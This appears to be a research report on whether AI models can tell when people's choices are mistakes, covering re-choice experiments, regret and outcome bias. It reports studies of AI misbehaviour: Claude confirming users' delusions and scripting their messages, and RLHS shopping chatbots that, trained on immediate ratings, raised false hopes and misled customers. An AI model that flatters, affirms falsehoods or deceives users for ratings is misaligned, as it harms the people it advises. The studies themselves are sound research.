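Binz and colleagues provide evidence that the usual ways of improving models can make them worse at predicting people. They assembled responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments and compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions, reason or process images. The further training made predictions worse in almost every comparison. In Qwen, a family of open models, training to follow instructions worsened predictions by 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation and by 0.16 in version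 3.5.

These effects are small, and the comparisons covered only openly released models. Still, the loss in experiments on reasoning was among the largest. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites what a base model has learned about human biases. If so, a model may get better at finding the best pension choice while getting worse at predicting how people fail to choose it. This decline in prediction does not seem inevitable, because Centaur, which researchers trained on human responses, predicted behaviour in new tasks better than its base model did.

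Language models can predict some human biases. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) found that people generally preferred to split a budget 50–50 rather than 60–40, but were more evenly divided when 60–40 was the existing arrangement. The models' predictions shifted in the same way.

However, a model can make the same choices as people for different reasons. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products, with each purchase described as something like either a treat or a routine replacement. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the description was treat-like, and people respond the same way. The theory they were testing is that people do this because a treat makes them care more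 about quality and less about price, but only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both changes.

These were also the models' own choices, not their judgements of other people's, but they are a reason to check a model's explanations separately from its predictions. A model might correctly predict that the worker will decline the match but be wrong about why, and whether she made a mistake depends on why she declined.

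### Claude's judgements of 1.5 million conversations

Laboratory gambles are very different from the choices people make in their own lives. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Anthropic's Claude models to look for harm in real conversations between Claude and its users. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. An action that does not fit a person's values is close to what this report calls a mistake, but the study covers only actions that Claude influenced.

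The sample was 1,499,397 consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four circumstances that might make distortion more likely, such as the user's vulnerability. Where the potential was moderate or severe, Opus judged whether distortion had actually happened. Finally, it summarized the conversations, and software grouped the summaries so that the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's messages.

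| What might be distorted | Severe potential, share of conversations | Distortion that Opus judged to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | between 0.01% and 0.076% | none found |
| Actions | between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs included some in which Claude confirmed a user's delusions of persecution. Those with severe potential for distorted actions included some in which users let Claude script their romantic messages word for word.

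Opus could label an action as actually distorted only if the conversation showed that the user had acted because of Claude and had either expressed regret or resentment or recognized that the action did not reflect their own judgement. In a typical case, someone sent an ex-partner a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". For beliefs, Opus instead had to decide that the belief was false, and most of the users concerned still held it.

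Regret brings the study closer to the choosers' own judgement than any of the others, because the choosers expressed it themselves. But they mentioned it in passing, often soon after a message had gone badly, and nobody asked them later whether they still felt that way. The count also leaves out people who regretted a message but didn't tell Claude, which is one reason Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably a lower bound.

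Models can also misread regret. *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026) reports that a classifier built on Meta's Llama 3.1 mistook anger for regret in social-media comments about Covid vaccines, and missed regret that people only implied. Opus 4.5 is a much stronger model and had detailed instructions for telling the two apart, but it may still mistake a user's anger at Claude for regret about following its advice.

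To check the ratings, one human labeller rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 comparisons. Opus chose the same level in 74% of them and came within one level in 96%. Random guessing on a four-level scale would come within one level about 63% of the time if the labeller used all the levels equally often, so the 96% is less impressive than it sounds. The exact agreement is respectable, although ratings of the potential to distort actions were among the less accurate.

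The labels for distortion that had actually happened were checked much less. Sharma and colleagues adjusted the instructions until Opus agreed with their own judgement on a handful of positive examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many false cases when they searched a large dataset for those examples. This is somewhat reassuring, but such distortion is so rare that even a very low rate of false alarms could matter. One false alarm in 10,000 conversations would account for more than half of the distorted actions in the table.

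In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distorting beliefs, value judgements or actions each received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations in which Opus found a distorted action received a much smaller share, but this partly results from how the label is defined, because expressions of regret are among the grounds for applying it.

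One explanation of the high ratings is that people enjoy flattery and ready-made answers at the time but will think less of them later. Sharma and colleagues also allow that people may have a robust wish to defer to the model. In that case, some users would deny that anything had gone wrong, and by their own standards they might be right. A thumbs-up is not enough to tell these explanations apart, because it records how someone felt about a conversation, not what they would say after thinking it over.

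### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have directly tested a language model's verdicts about which choices were mistakes against what the people who made those choices think on reflection. For the pension form, researchers would ask many workers whether declining had helped them get what they wanted, then compare their answers with the model's verdicts.

Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users in future research. They could not do so with their data because privacy restrictions limited them to analysing conversations one at a time, without seeing what the same person said or did afterwards.

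## Does choosing again with better information reveal a mistake?

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais asked Leonard Savage, an American statistician who was developing a theory of rational choice, to choose between imaginary gambles. Savage's answers broke a rule of his own theory. After thinking it over, he changed one answer, and in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he called his original answer an error. He granted that preferences are subjective and so in one sense cannot be wrong, but held that "in a different, more subtle sense they can be". In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to detect this kind of mistake in other people.

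When Savage took his second look, he was choosing again with better information. If the worker who declined the pension match joins after someone explains the form, her new choice seems to confirm the model's verdict in the same way. Researchers have given voters and insurance buyers better information about real decisions, but the most careful experiments on choosing again use gambles, because theory specifies exactly which choices between gambles conflict.

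### The rule that Savage broke

Savage's gambles are easiest to compare as lotteries in which someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Savage at first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, naturally enough, since Gamble 1 would make him rich for certain. He also preferred Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, since it offers a much larger prize at nearly the same odds. But within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both gambles, so they give him no reason to prefer either one. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Anyone who prefers 1 to 2 should therefore prefer 3 to 4. When Savage laid the gambles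 out this way, he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

The rule he had broken is the independence axiom, an axiom here being a basic rule of consistent choice. Write p ≻ q for choosing lottery p over lottery q, let λ be a probability above zero, and let r be any third lottery. The axiom then requires that

if p ≻ q, then λp + (1 − λ)r ≻ λq + (1 − λ)r.

Mixing the same r into both p and q should not change the choice between them. In Savage's case, λ is 0.11, p is $500,000 for certain, and q is a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. The value of r is $500,000 in the first pair and nothing in the second.

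Together with a few other axioms, independence implies expected utility theory, in which a person gives each outcome a number u and picks the gamble with the highest probability-weighted average of u. No such numbers fit Savage's first answers, because preferring Gamble 1 requires 0.11u($500,000) to be greater than 0.10u($2,500,000) + 0.01u($0), and preferring Gamble 4 requires it to be smaller.

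Allais thought the first answers were reasonable. Someone who loses on Gamble 2 has given up a guaranteed fortune, whereas someone who loses on Gamble 4 would almost certainly have lost on Gamble 3 too. A person who dreads the first kind of loss more may break the axiom on purpose. A violation is therefore not enough to show a mistake, and the question is whether a second choice can provide the missing evidence.

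### Early attempts at persuasion

Kenneth MacCrimmon, who began this line of experiments in 1968, had business executives make some choices and read arguments on both sides, then discussed five rules of rational choice with them for about half an hour. By the end, most of their choices followed the rules, according to a review of the field by Benjamin and colleagues. But the discussion would have made it fairly obvious which answers MacCrimmon preferred, so the result may partly reflect a demand effect, a change in people's answers caused by their guess at what the questioner wants.

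In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead of conversation. People answered Allais's problem and a second one that tests a related rule, read an argument for the opposite choice in Allais's problem, and then answered both again. Most broke the theory's rules in both problems, and few changed their minds.

In a second experiment, people read an argument for the independence axiom and one against it before choosing. They rated the argument against it as more convincing, yet most of them then followed the axiom in Allais's problem. People's choices can evidently conflict with their opinion of a rule, so a good test needs to record both.

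### Letting people pick their own rules

Nielsen and Rehbeck recorded both without arguing with anyone. They count breaking a rule as a mistake if the person would no longer do so after understanding the rule and what her choices imply. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, began by choosing rules. A picture showed each rule, with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Transitivity, for example, is the rule that someone who chooses A over B and B over C will choose A over C. Participants decided whether to have the rule determine their choice between A and C or to make it themselves, and their pay could depend on this decision.

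Six of the rules were standard axioms. Another six, the control axioms, were their opposites. For example, one rule picks C over A for someone who has chosen A over B and B over C. Nobody has a good reason to want a control axiom, so people who accept one are probably confused, eager to please or tired of choosing. Six meaningless rules made the pairs of opposites harder to spot.

Participants then made 33 lottery choices, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had designed to provoke as many violations as possible. Finally, the computer showed them each conflict between a rule they had picked and the lotteries they had chosen. They could give up the rule, change their lottery choices, do both or do nothing, and their pay could depend on either the original or the revised decisions.

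About 85% of participants picked each real axiom as a rule they wanted to follow, and only about 10% picked each control, so they were not agreeing to just any rule. But those who picked an axiom were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not picked it, a difference that could be chance.

| Response to a conflict | Real axioms (468 conflicts) | Control axioms (124 conflicts) |
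|---|---|---|
| Changed the lottery choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Gave up the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict alone | 37% | 33% |
| Did both, or made changes that still conflicted | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistaken lottery choices. The control column is a reason to discount that figure somewhat, because in a fifth of those conflicts people changed their choices to fit an absurd rule. People who pick absurd rules may be unusually confused, so a fairer comparison uses only those who had picked both an axiom and its opposite. They changed their lotteries in 40% of conflicts with the axiom and 19% of conflicts with the control. Apparently, some people change their choices when shown a conflict with any rule, but they do so about twice as often when the rule is sensible.

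The average also combines very different results for different axioms. Participants changed their lotteries in 78% of conflicts with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when only A and B are on offer. They changed their lotteries in only 34% of conflicts with Savage's own axiom, and left 47% of those conflicts unchanged.

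A follow-up with 500 people online focused on independence and found less support for it. Participants changed their lotteries to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31% as well, so the revisions towards independence are very weak evidence that anyone had seen an error. The more reflective participants did not favour the axiom either, though Savage might have hoped they would. People who scored above average on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers changed their lotteries about as often as they gave up the rule, while those who scored below average changed their lotteries about twice as often as they gave up the rule.

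The conflicts that people left unresolved are also hard to interpret. In the laboratory, participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise for a given axiom and 40% at their last, a difference that could be chance. But in a version where people paid $1 to choose for themselves, and so picked more rules and faced more conflicts, the figure rose from 33% to 65%. Many of them had probably grown tired of revising, in which case keeping a choice is poor evidence that they endorsed it.

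### Showing people the same decision twice

Without mentioning a rule, Benjamin and colleagues had 596 Cornell students make hypothetical investment choices that would fix how much they could spend each year in retirement. The students faced the same choices in several forms. One form showed an investment as a gamble that led to a second gamble, while another showed only the final amounts and their odds. Among the 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later, the first answers to these two forms differed 26.1% of the time.

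When two answers disagreed, the computer displayed them side by side with a question about whether it made sense for them to differ. The student could then change either answer, swap them or leave them as they were. Independence as a whole is hard to grasp, so Benjamin and colleagues had divided it into six steps, each nearly self-explanatory. This let them avoid lecturing people or confusing them.

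About half of the offers to revise were placebos, in which the two answers already agreed. The returning students revised towards agreement in 46.0% of the inconsistent cases and changed their answers in only 1.9% of the placebo cases, so people do not revise merely because someone asks. But the wording of the screens may have produced another kind of demand effect. The screens for inconsistent answers told students that they had chosen one option in one question, "but" the other option in another. Benjamin and colleagues now think that "but" hinted at an error, and recommend "and". The placebo screens had no such hint, so they cannot show how many students revised because of it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's control axioms are better for this purpose, because participants saw conflicts with absurd rules described in the same words as conflicts with sensible ones. The two researchers left out placebos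 for fear of tiring people further.

The students said that 45.7% of their revisions corrected a mistake they had made the first time, and that they made another 38.4% because answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both kinds as support for the axioms, which is reasonable if the aim is to learn what people want now. But only the first kind is evidence that the original choice was a mistake.

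By the end of the second session, inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4% of the possible number to 8.4%. If the students had been uncovering settled preferences, their revised choices in the first session should have closely matched their revised choices in the second. They matched 72.2% of the time, compared with 68.1% for the unrevised choices and about 49% for random ones. Most students faced different sums of money in the two sessions, but even among those who faced the same sums, the improvement was only about five percentage points. The students became much more consistent within a session but only slightly more consistent between sessions, perhaps because some of them disliked noticing their own contradictions.

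Revision did not reduce violations of one of the six steps, which Benjamin and colleagues call the irrelevance of counterfactual choices. Suppose a 50-year-old must choose between a certain $72,000 a year and an even chance of $52,000 or $108,000. In one version, she turned down a safe $100,000 a year when she was 35. In the other, she is in the same position but never made that earlier choice. Under this axiom, the earlier choice should not matter, but students' answers to the two versions differed 13.9% of the time at the start and 14.2% at the end.

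Benjamin and colleagues suspect that regret explains this. Someone who gave up $100,000 a year may see $72,000 as a loss, and may act differently to avoid feeling worse. They tested one such account, which predicts that people will take more risks after turning down the safe option, and found no sign of this. The cause is therefore uncertain, but people kept these differences despite repeated chances to remove them, so it would be rash to call them mistakes.

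### Regret as a reason

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of how regret can justify breaking an axiom. One lottery offers a 20% chance of €30, a 42% chance of €9 and otherwise nothing. Another offers the same chance of €30 but only a 38% chance of €9. The first has better odds, so under stochastic dominance everyone should choose it.

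But a single random number determines what both lotteries pay. For a fifth of the possible numbers, the first lottery pays nothing and the second pays €30. For another fifth, the first pays €30 and the second pays €9. A person who would hate to go home with nothing after missing €30 might sensibly accept slightly worse odds to avoid it. Herweg and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment with smaller prizes in which 42% of 90 people chose the second lottery.

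Economists disagree about whether avoiding regret is rational, but that matters little when judging whether a choice was a mistake. If the chooser would feel regret and minds feeling it, the regret is a consequence of her choice, and a model that includes only money omits something she cares about. She could still misjudge how bad she would feel, but that is a different mistake from misjudging the odds.

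### People who stand by their violations

Slovic and Tversky's result has held up. Herweg and colleagues point out that the original study asked 29 people to make hypothetical choices, but that Humphrey and Kruse reached similar conclusions with modern methods in 2024 and 2025. Humphrey and Kruse showed people arguments against their choices and let them choose again. People often kept to choices that broke the axiom, apparently because they found those choices reasonable in the circumstances.

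Herweg and colleagues then modified Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment to make rejecting an axiom easier. They dropped the control axioms, called the rules "choice assistants", and showed 237 people in Bonn how the two lotteries' prizes lined up, so that people could see what they might regret. In the last stage, people reviewed all their lottery choices for an axiom together, whether or not they had broken it. They classify a violation as a mistake if the person ended up wanting the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if she ended up not wanting the axiom and still breaking it.

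With four axioms per person, there were 948 cases. The person never broke the axiom in 561 of them, and 147 were too mixed to classify. Of the remaining 240, about 70% were intentional violations and 30% were mistakes. By this standard, a model that called all 240 violations mistakes would have been wrong about 70% of the time.

The intentional share ranged from 45% for stochastic dominance to 91% for branch independence. Under branch independence, if two lotteries pay the same amount on some of the tickets, changing that shared amount should not change anyone's choice. Savage's gambles test this rule, since his two pairs differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay. Unlike Savage, most people in Bonn who broke the rule and gave a clear answer did not call that an error.

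"Intentional" may be too strong a word. In about 71% of the intentional cases, the person had declined to use the axiom at the start and did not change that decision. Someone who preferred to make her own choices, broke the rule without noticing and then clicked through the last stage would count as an intentional violator. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that people in their own version may turn a rule down because they expect to follow it anyway.

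Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory data one axiom at a time, giving each person equal weight. People were clearly more likely to revise towards a real axiom than towards its control for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Bayle and colleagues found no firm evidence that people saw their violations of the other four as mistakes, but this doesn't show that they didn't. Two of the control axioms had produced only seven and eight conflicts, too few for a useful comparison.

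Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans, testing only the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Participants who broke the axiom after choosing to follow it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the control axiom. The effect held but was much smaller than in the original laboratory data, where the figures were 71% and 17%. Online participants may have been less attentive, since about half of them chose to follow the control axiom, a rule that would have reversed their own choices.

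### Why the experiments disagree

The best-supported difference between the studies is which people they counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had picked an axiom and then broken it, while Herweg and colleagues included everyone. When Herweg and colleagues removed the people who had not picked the axiom at the start, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom, including from 45% to 13% for stochastic dominance.

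Both ways of counting are defensible, but they measure different things. Nielsen and Rehbeck's restriction makes sense for finding out whether people regret breaking rules they hold, because someone who never wanted to follow a rule does not fail by her own standards when she breaks it. But a model usually has no information about which rules a person holds. If it labels a choice a mistake based only on the violation, its accuracy depends on everyone who might have made that choice, including people who reject the rule.

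The absurd rules may also have made the sensible ones look better. Between 82 and 90% of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants picked each real axiom, compared with 40 to 83% in Bonn. Herweg and colleagues left out these controls, but they also changed the pictures and the wording and showed all the choices for an axiom together, so nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to each change. They tested the layout of the lotteries, and for three of the four axioms it made little difference to the share of violations that were intentional.

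Misunderstanding probably explains part of the disagreement over independence. Bayle and colleagues note that three of the axioms people seldom corrected involve mixtures of lotteries, which are hard to think about, and that people may not see a violation even when someone points it out. Benjamin and colleagues divided independence into easy steps, and violations fell for every step except the one that seems to involve regret. A person who keeps violating independence might therefore be confused by the mixtures, or might understand them and care about regret, and her second choice would be the same either way.

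### Using re-choice to test a model

Suppose a model labels the worker's refusal of the pension match a mistake. An investigator then explains the match and lets her choose again, and this time she accepts it. Her new choice supports the model's verdict only if she changed her mind because of what she learned about the match, and she may have had other reasons.

She may have guessed that nobody would raise the subject again unless she had got it wrong. A placebo revision can measure this effect. The investigator should make the same offer, in the same words, to workers who also declined but whose refusals the model classified as sound. Workers who joined the scheme are a poor comparison, because hearing about the match gives them no reason to leave. If 40% of the workers whose refusals the model classified as mistakes switch, and 15% of the comparison group do, the first group is 25 percentage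 points more likely to switch. If both groups switch equally often, the verdicts don't help predict which of the workers who declined will change their minds. If the workers also see the verdicts, the investigator can attach sham verdicts, which the model never gave, to some choices to measure how many people simply agree.

A placebo won't reveal that the explanation was one-sided. If the explanation mentions the £125 a month from her employer but leaves out the £125 she would lose from her pay, many people will join and some will be worse off by their own standards. Even accurate and relevant facts can sway a choice. When Herweg and colleagues listed each lottery's prizes and odds in order, none of 112 people violated stochastic dominance. When they showed how the prizes lined up, 52% violated it at least once. The list makes the better odds obvious but hides the possible regret, so it is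 not clear which group was better informed. For the pension, one remedy is to ask people who joined and people who declined what mattered to them, and include the facts that both groups mention.

The wish to look consistent can push the worker either way. If the investigator reminds her that she believes in never turning down free money, she may join only to remove the contradiction. Or she may refuse again because joining would mean admitting a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck addressed the first problem by making it as easy to give up the principle as to change the choice. Asking her again some weeks later, without showing her what she said before, would help with both problems.

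Misunderstanding and fatigue mostly lead people to stick with their earlier choices, which makes real mistakes look like firm preferences. An investigator can have the worker explain the offer in her own words before she decides, and put the decision near the start of the session. It also helps to make her choose actively, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did online, instead of treating her earlier refusal as the default.

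A switch is also weak evidence of a mistake if she declined in March, when her rent was overdue, and joins in October, after clearing the debt. A short gap between the choices avoids this problem but leaves no time to find out whether her new answer lasts. The investigator can ask her to choose as if it were still March, but then her choice is hypothetical and relies on her memory of how short of money she was.

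For these reasons, the investigator should record more than whether she switched. Her switch is good evidence of a mistake if she had misread the form, her finances have not changed, and she would have joined in March had she understood it. If she had understood the offer and says that thinking about it changed what she wants, the model's verdict on her first choice was probably wrong, even though she has done what it recommended.

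## Does later regret show that a choice was a mistake?

When an investigator lets someone choose again, the way the second choice is set up may influence the answer. Regret often arises without prompting. If the worker who declined the pension match tells her daughter at sixty that she wishes she had joined, nobody has confronted her with a contradiction or hinted that she should change her mind. She is judging by her own standards, which are the ones that matter, and she has lived with the consequences, whereas most people in the re-choice experiments were choosing between small or imaginary sums.

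Wishing one had chosen differently is not the same as judging that the choice was a mistake, although people often express both in the same words. It also differs from expecting regret before choosing, which can be a sensible reason to avoid a gamble.

### Satisfaction before and after the facts come out

People can be very pleased with a purchase at first, then less pleased once they learn what they bought. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with shopping chatbots. Developers often train chatbots by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Liang and colleagues suspected that ratings given right after a conversation would reward a chatbot for raising false hopes, because a customer can then rate only what she expects to happen.

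In the simulated shop, a customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has three to choose from. The chatbot has a list of each product's features, but the customer has to ask the chatbot about them. Her score is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if her purchase lacks the feature. Otherwise, her score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid, so a customer who pays $1,860 when a suitable television costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

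Liang and colleagues first trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, on ratings from a larger model that played the customer. With immediate ratings, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average score fell to −0.71, and most of the simulated customers had bought the wrong thing. When the customer gave ratings after learning something about how the purchase turned out, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the average score rose to 0.18.

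Next, 200 online participants shopped using versions of a newer model, Llama-3-8B, trained in each of these ways. Each participant received a requirement for a product, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. Liang and colleagues counted a return as regret.

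| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's regret differed clearly between the two chatbots, although their immediate ratings barely did. But this was an easy test of regret as a measure. The experimenters had told people what to want, so a product without the feature was plainly a failure, and nobody had time to start wanting something else.

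Even so, the returns don't show that the buyers chose badly, because they could learn about the products only from a chatbot that sometimes gave them false information. Bernheim and colleagues judge a choice by what a planner with only the buyer's information would do, and such a planner would often have bought the same television. The returns are good evidence of bad advice, but a model that labelled the purchases as the buyers' mistakes would be attributing the chatbot's errors to the buyers.

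Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how long to wait before asking. They add up the consequences of a choice step by step, giving each step γ times the weight of the one before, where γ is less than 1. If someone compares two courses of action after seeing N steps of each, her comparison can be off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst that can happen in a single step. The error shrinks as N grows. A worker who declined at 34 and looks back at 44 has had ten years of extra pay and no years of retirement, so she has enjoyed most of the benefit of declining and paid almost none of the cost.

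However, the proof holds her preferences fixed. If the investigator waits until she is seventy, she will know far more about the consequences, but she will also have had 36 years to change what she wants. Her regret might then reflect changed preferences rather than a mistaken choice.

### Sound decisions that turn out badly

Suppose 200 people all want the most money on average. Half take an 80% chance of $1,000 over a sure $300. Their gamble is worth $800 on average, so they chose well. The other half take a 20% chance of $1,000 over the same $300. Their gamble is worth only $200 on average, so they made a mistake. Suppose also that the results match the odds exactly, and that all the losers regret their choice but none of the winners do.

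| | Won, no regret | Lost, regret |
|---|---|---|
| 100 who took the 80% chance (sound) | 80 | 20 |
| 100 who took the 20% chance (mistake) | 20 | 80 |

Regret marks 20 sound choices as mistakes and misses 20 real ones, so it is right about 160 people out of 200. A model that judged every choice perfectly by the odds would therefore match regret only 80% of the time, while a model that classified every losing choice as a mistake would match it every time. An investigator who used regret as the reference standard would prefer the worse model.

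Regret is also a much worse sign of a mistake at other odds. If the first group had taken a 40% chance of $1,000, worth $400 on average, they would still have chosen well, but 60 of the 100 would have lost and regretted it.

Results strongly influence how people judge decisions, though they aren't the only influence. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 40 people rated the thinking behind various decisions about gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man chose between an 80% chance of $300 and a sure $200. The raters could assume that a fair roulette wheel decided the result and that they knew everything relevant that he knew. When he gambled, they rated his thinking 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected their ratings even when he took the sure $200. Those ratings averaged 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and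 9.3 if it would have won.

Baron and Hershey found the same bias with medical decisions, though in an experiment on only 20 students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated part of it with 692 people online. Participants read about a man with a heart condition who could have an operation that would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but that kills 8% of patients. Each participant read that the operation had either succeeded or failed. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated a physician's decision to operate at 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient had made the decision himself, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90.

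Whether this is an error depends on what people mean by a good decision. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes ought to count, and seven said no, although outcomes had affected their own ratings. In the replication, the average answer was that outcomes probably should count. Only 44 people thought otherwise, and they too gave higher ratings after a success. So some people seem to break their own rule, but many others believe outcomes should count. If the worker at sixty calls her decision bad, she may only mean that it ended badly.

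These raters judged strangers. A person judging her own choice knows more about her reasons but also feels the loss, so her bias could be smaller or larger than theirs.

Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is some reason to suspect a bad decision if an observer doesn't know what the chooser knew. In the invented example, regret was four times as common among the people who had chosen badly. A large difference in regret between two groups who faced similar risks therefore suggests that the group with more regret chose worse, even if we can't tell which of its members did.

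### Remembering what one knew

Learning how things turned out can also change a person's memory of how likely that result seemed. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper reprinted in 2003, Fischhoff had students read about little-known events, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimate the chances of four possible outcomes. Some first read which outcome had supposedly occurred. In one group, students who didn't know the result gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory, and those who read that the British won gave them 57.2%. Across 24 such comparisons, reading that something had happened raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

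Telling students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened helped very little. Fischhoff found that the average increase was still 9.2 points. He thought this effect could produce undeserved regret. Someone surprised by an event later sees it as having been likely and blames herself for not acting on knowledge she never had. If the worker had joined and the fund had then collapsed, she might well remember having a bad feeling about it.

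FORRT's atlas of replications lists one successful attempt to repeat the experiment in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* and two failed ones. The successful attempt, with 890 people, repeated the version in which people try to disregard the outcome, which is the closest to looking back on one's own choice. The failures date from 2024 and 2025. Both also examined depressive symptoms and may come from the same project, so they may not be independent.

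### Things done and things left undone

Regret also depends on whether a person acted or failed to act, and on how long ago. In *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret* (1994), Gilovich and Medvec argued that actions hurt more at first and inactions hurt more in the long run. In one study, they asked 32 people at bus stops and laundromats in Ithaca, New York, to compare their biggest regret of each kind. Looking back on the past week, 53% regretted the action more, but looking back on their whole lives, 84% regretted the inaction more.

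The long-run figure has not replicated well. Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, analysed cards that 2,600 visitors had filled in at a Chicago museum. When asked about the last few days, 58% regretted an action more than an inaction. When asked about their lives so far, 49% regretted an inaction more. The shift was in the predicted direction, but was only about seven percentage points. Many visitors were probably young, which may explain part of the difference from the original figure. According to FORRT's entry for *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an earlier replication also failed to reproduce the study behind the long-run figure, though it did find the pattern, more weakly, in three other studies.

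How often people report a regret is also different from how much it hurts. *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?* (Towers, Williams and colleagues, 2016) found that adults more often named an inaction as a lifetime regret, but that regrets about actions were slightly more intense. It found no sign that time strengthened one kind or weakened the other. Daniel Kahneman had argued that old regrets about inaction are mostly wistful and not very troubling. Gilovich and Medvec disagreed, and the three discussed the question in *Varieties of regret* (1998). Wistful regret about a pension decision is weak evidence that the decision was a mistake.

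A worker can give up an employer's pension match either by acting or by doing nothing. If her employer enrols her automatically, she has to opt out, while a worker elsewhere can decline the same match by not returning a form. If the first worker regrets her choice more after a month, she hasn't necessarily made the worse mistake.

Two of the explanations that Richardson and Gilovich give for lasting regrets about inaction are reasons to be wary of using regret to judge a choice. People exaggerate how well things would have gone had they acted, and the fears that held them back come to seem less compelling. A sixty-year-old who has paid her rent on time for decades may no longer appreciate how frightening it was to be two months behind. She would then regret declining because she underrates a good reason she had for it.

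### People who regret nothing

A lack of regret doesn't show that a person chose well. She may have grown used to the consequences or persuaded herself that the choice was right. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had women rate household products, choose one of two to keep, and then rate the products again. The second time, they rated the chosen product higher and the rejected one lower. Brehm took this as evidence that people justify their choices to themselves.

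Keith Chen and Jane Risen found a flaw in this design in 2010. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice reveals something about what a person already preferred. A woman who rates a toaster and a lamp equally but picks the toaster probably liked it slightly more from the start, and her second rating may simply be more accurate. Later experiments that avoid this problem still find that choosing changes people's ratings, but by less.

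Towers and colleagues found that people who felt more justified in a decision regretted it less intensely. People may talk themselves out of regret, but it is equally possible that those with good reasons had less to regret. Richardson and Gilovich report more direct evidence for the first explanation: people do more mental work to come to terms with regrettable actions they can't undo than with inactions. If so, judging by later regret will tend to miss mistaken actions that can't be undone, including some of the most serious mistakes.

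Other people never find out what they missed. The worker can't regret losing her employer's money if she never learns that it was on offer. In the shopping experiment, people who bought nothing likewise received no further information, even if a suitable product had been available. But ignorance can also increase regret. In *New psychology research uncovers a "hidden source" of regret* (2022), Sanchez describes work by Daniel Feiler and Johannes Müller-Trede suggesting that people may regret a decision less when they can observe the alternative they gave up. A worker who knows only that her colleagues joined may imagine them much richer than they are.

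Finally, some people regret a choice and never mention it. This matters most when investigators rely on volunteered regret, as Sharma and colleagues had to when they counted the users who came back to tell Claude. A follow-up survey reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model labels 100 workers' refusals of a pension match as mistakes, and 40 of those workers answer a survey five years later. If 30 of them regret declining, that is 75% of those who replied. But the other 60 workers' views are unknown, so the true figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

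### Being glad afterwards

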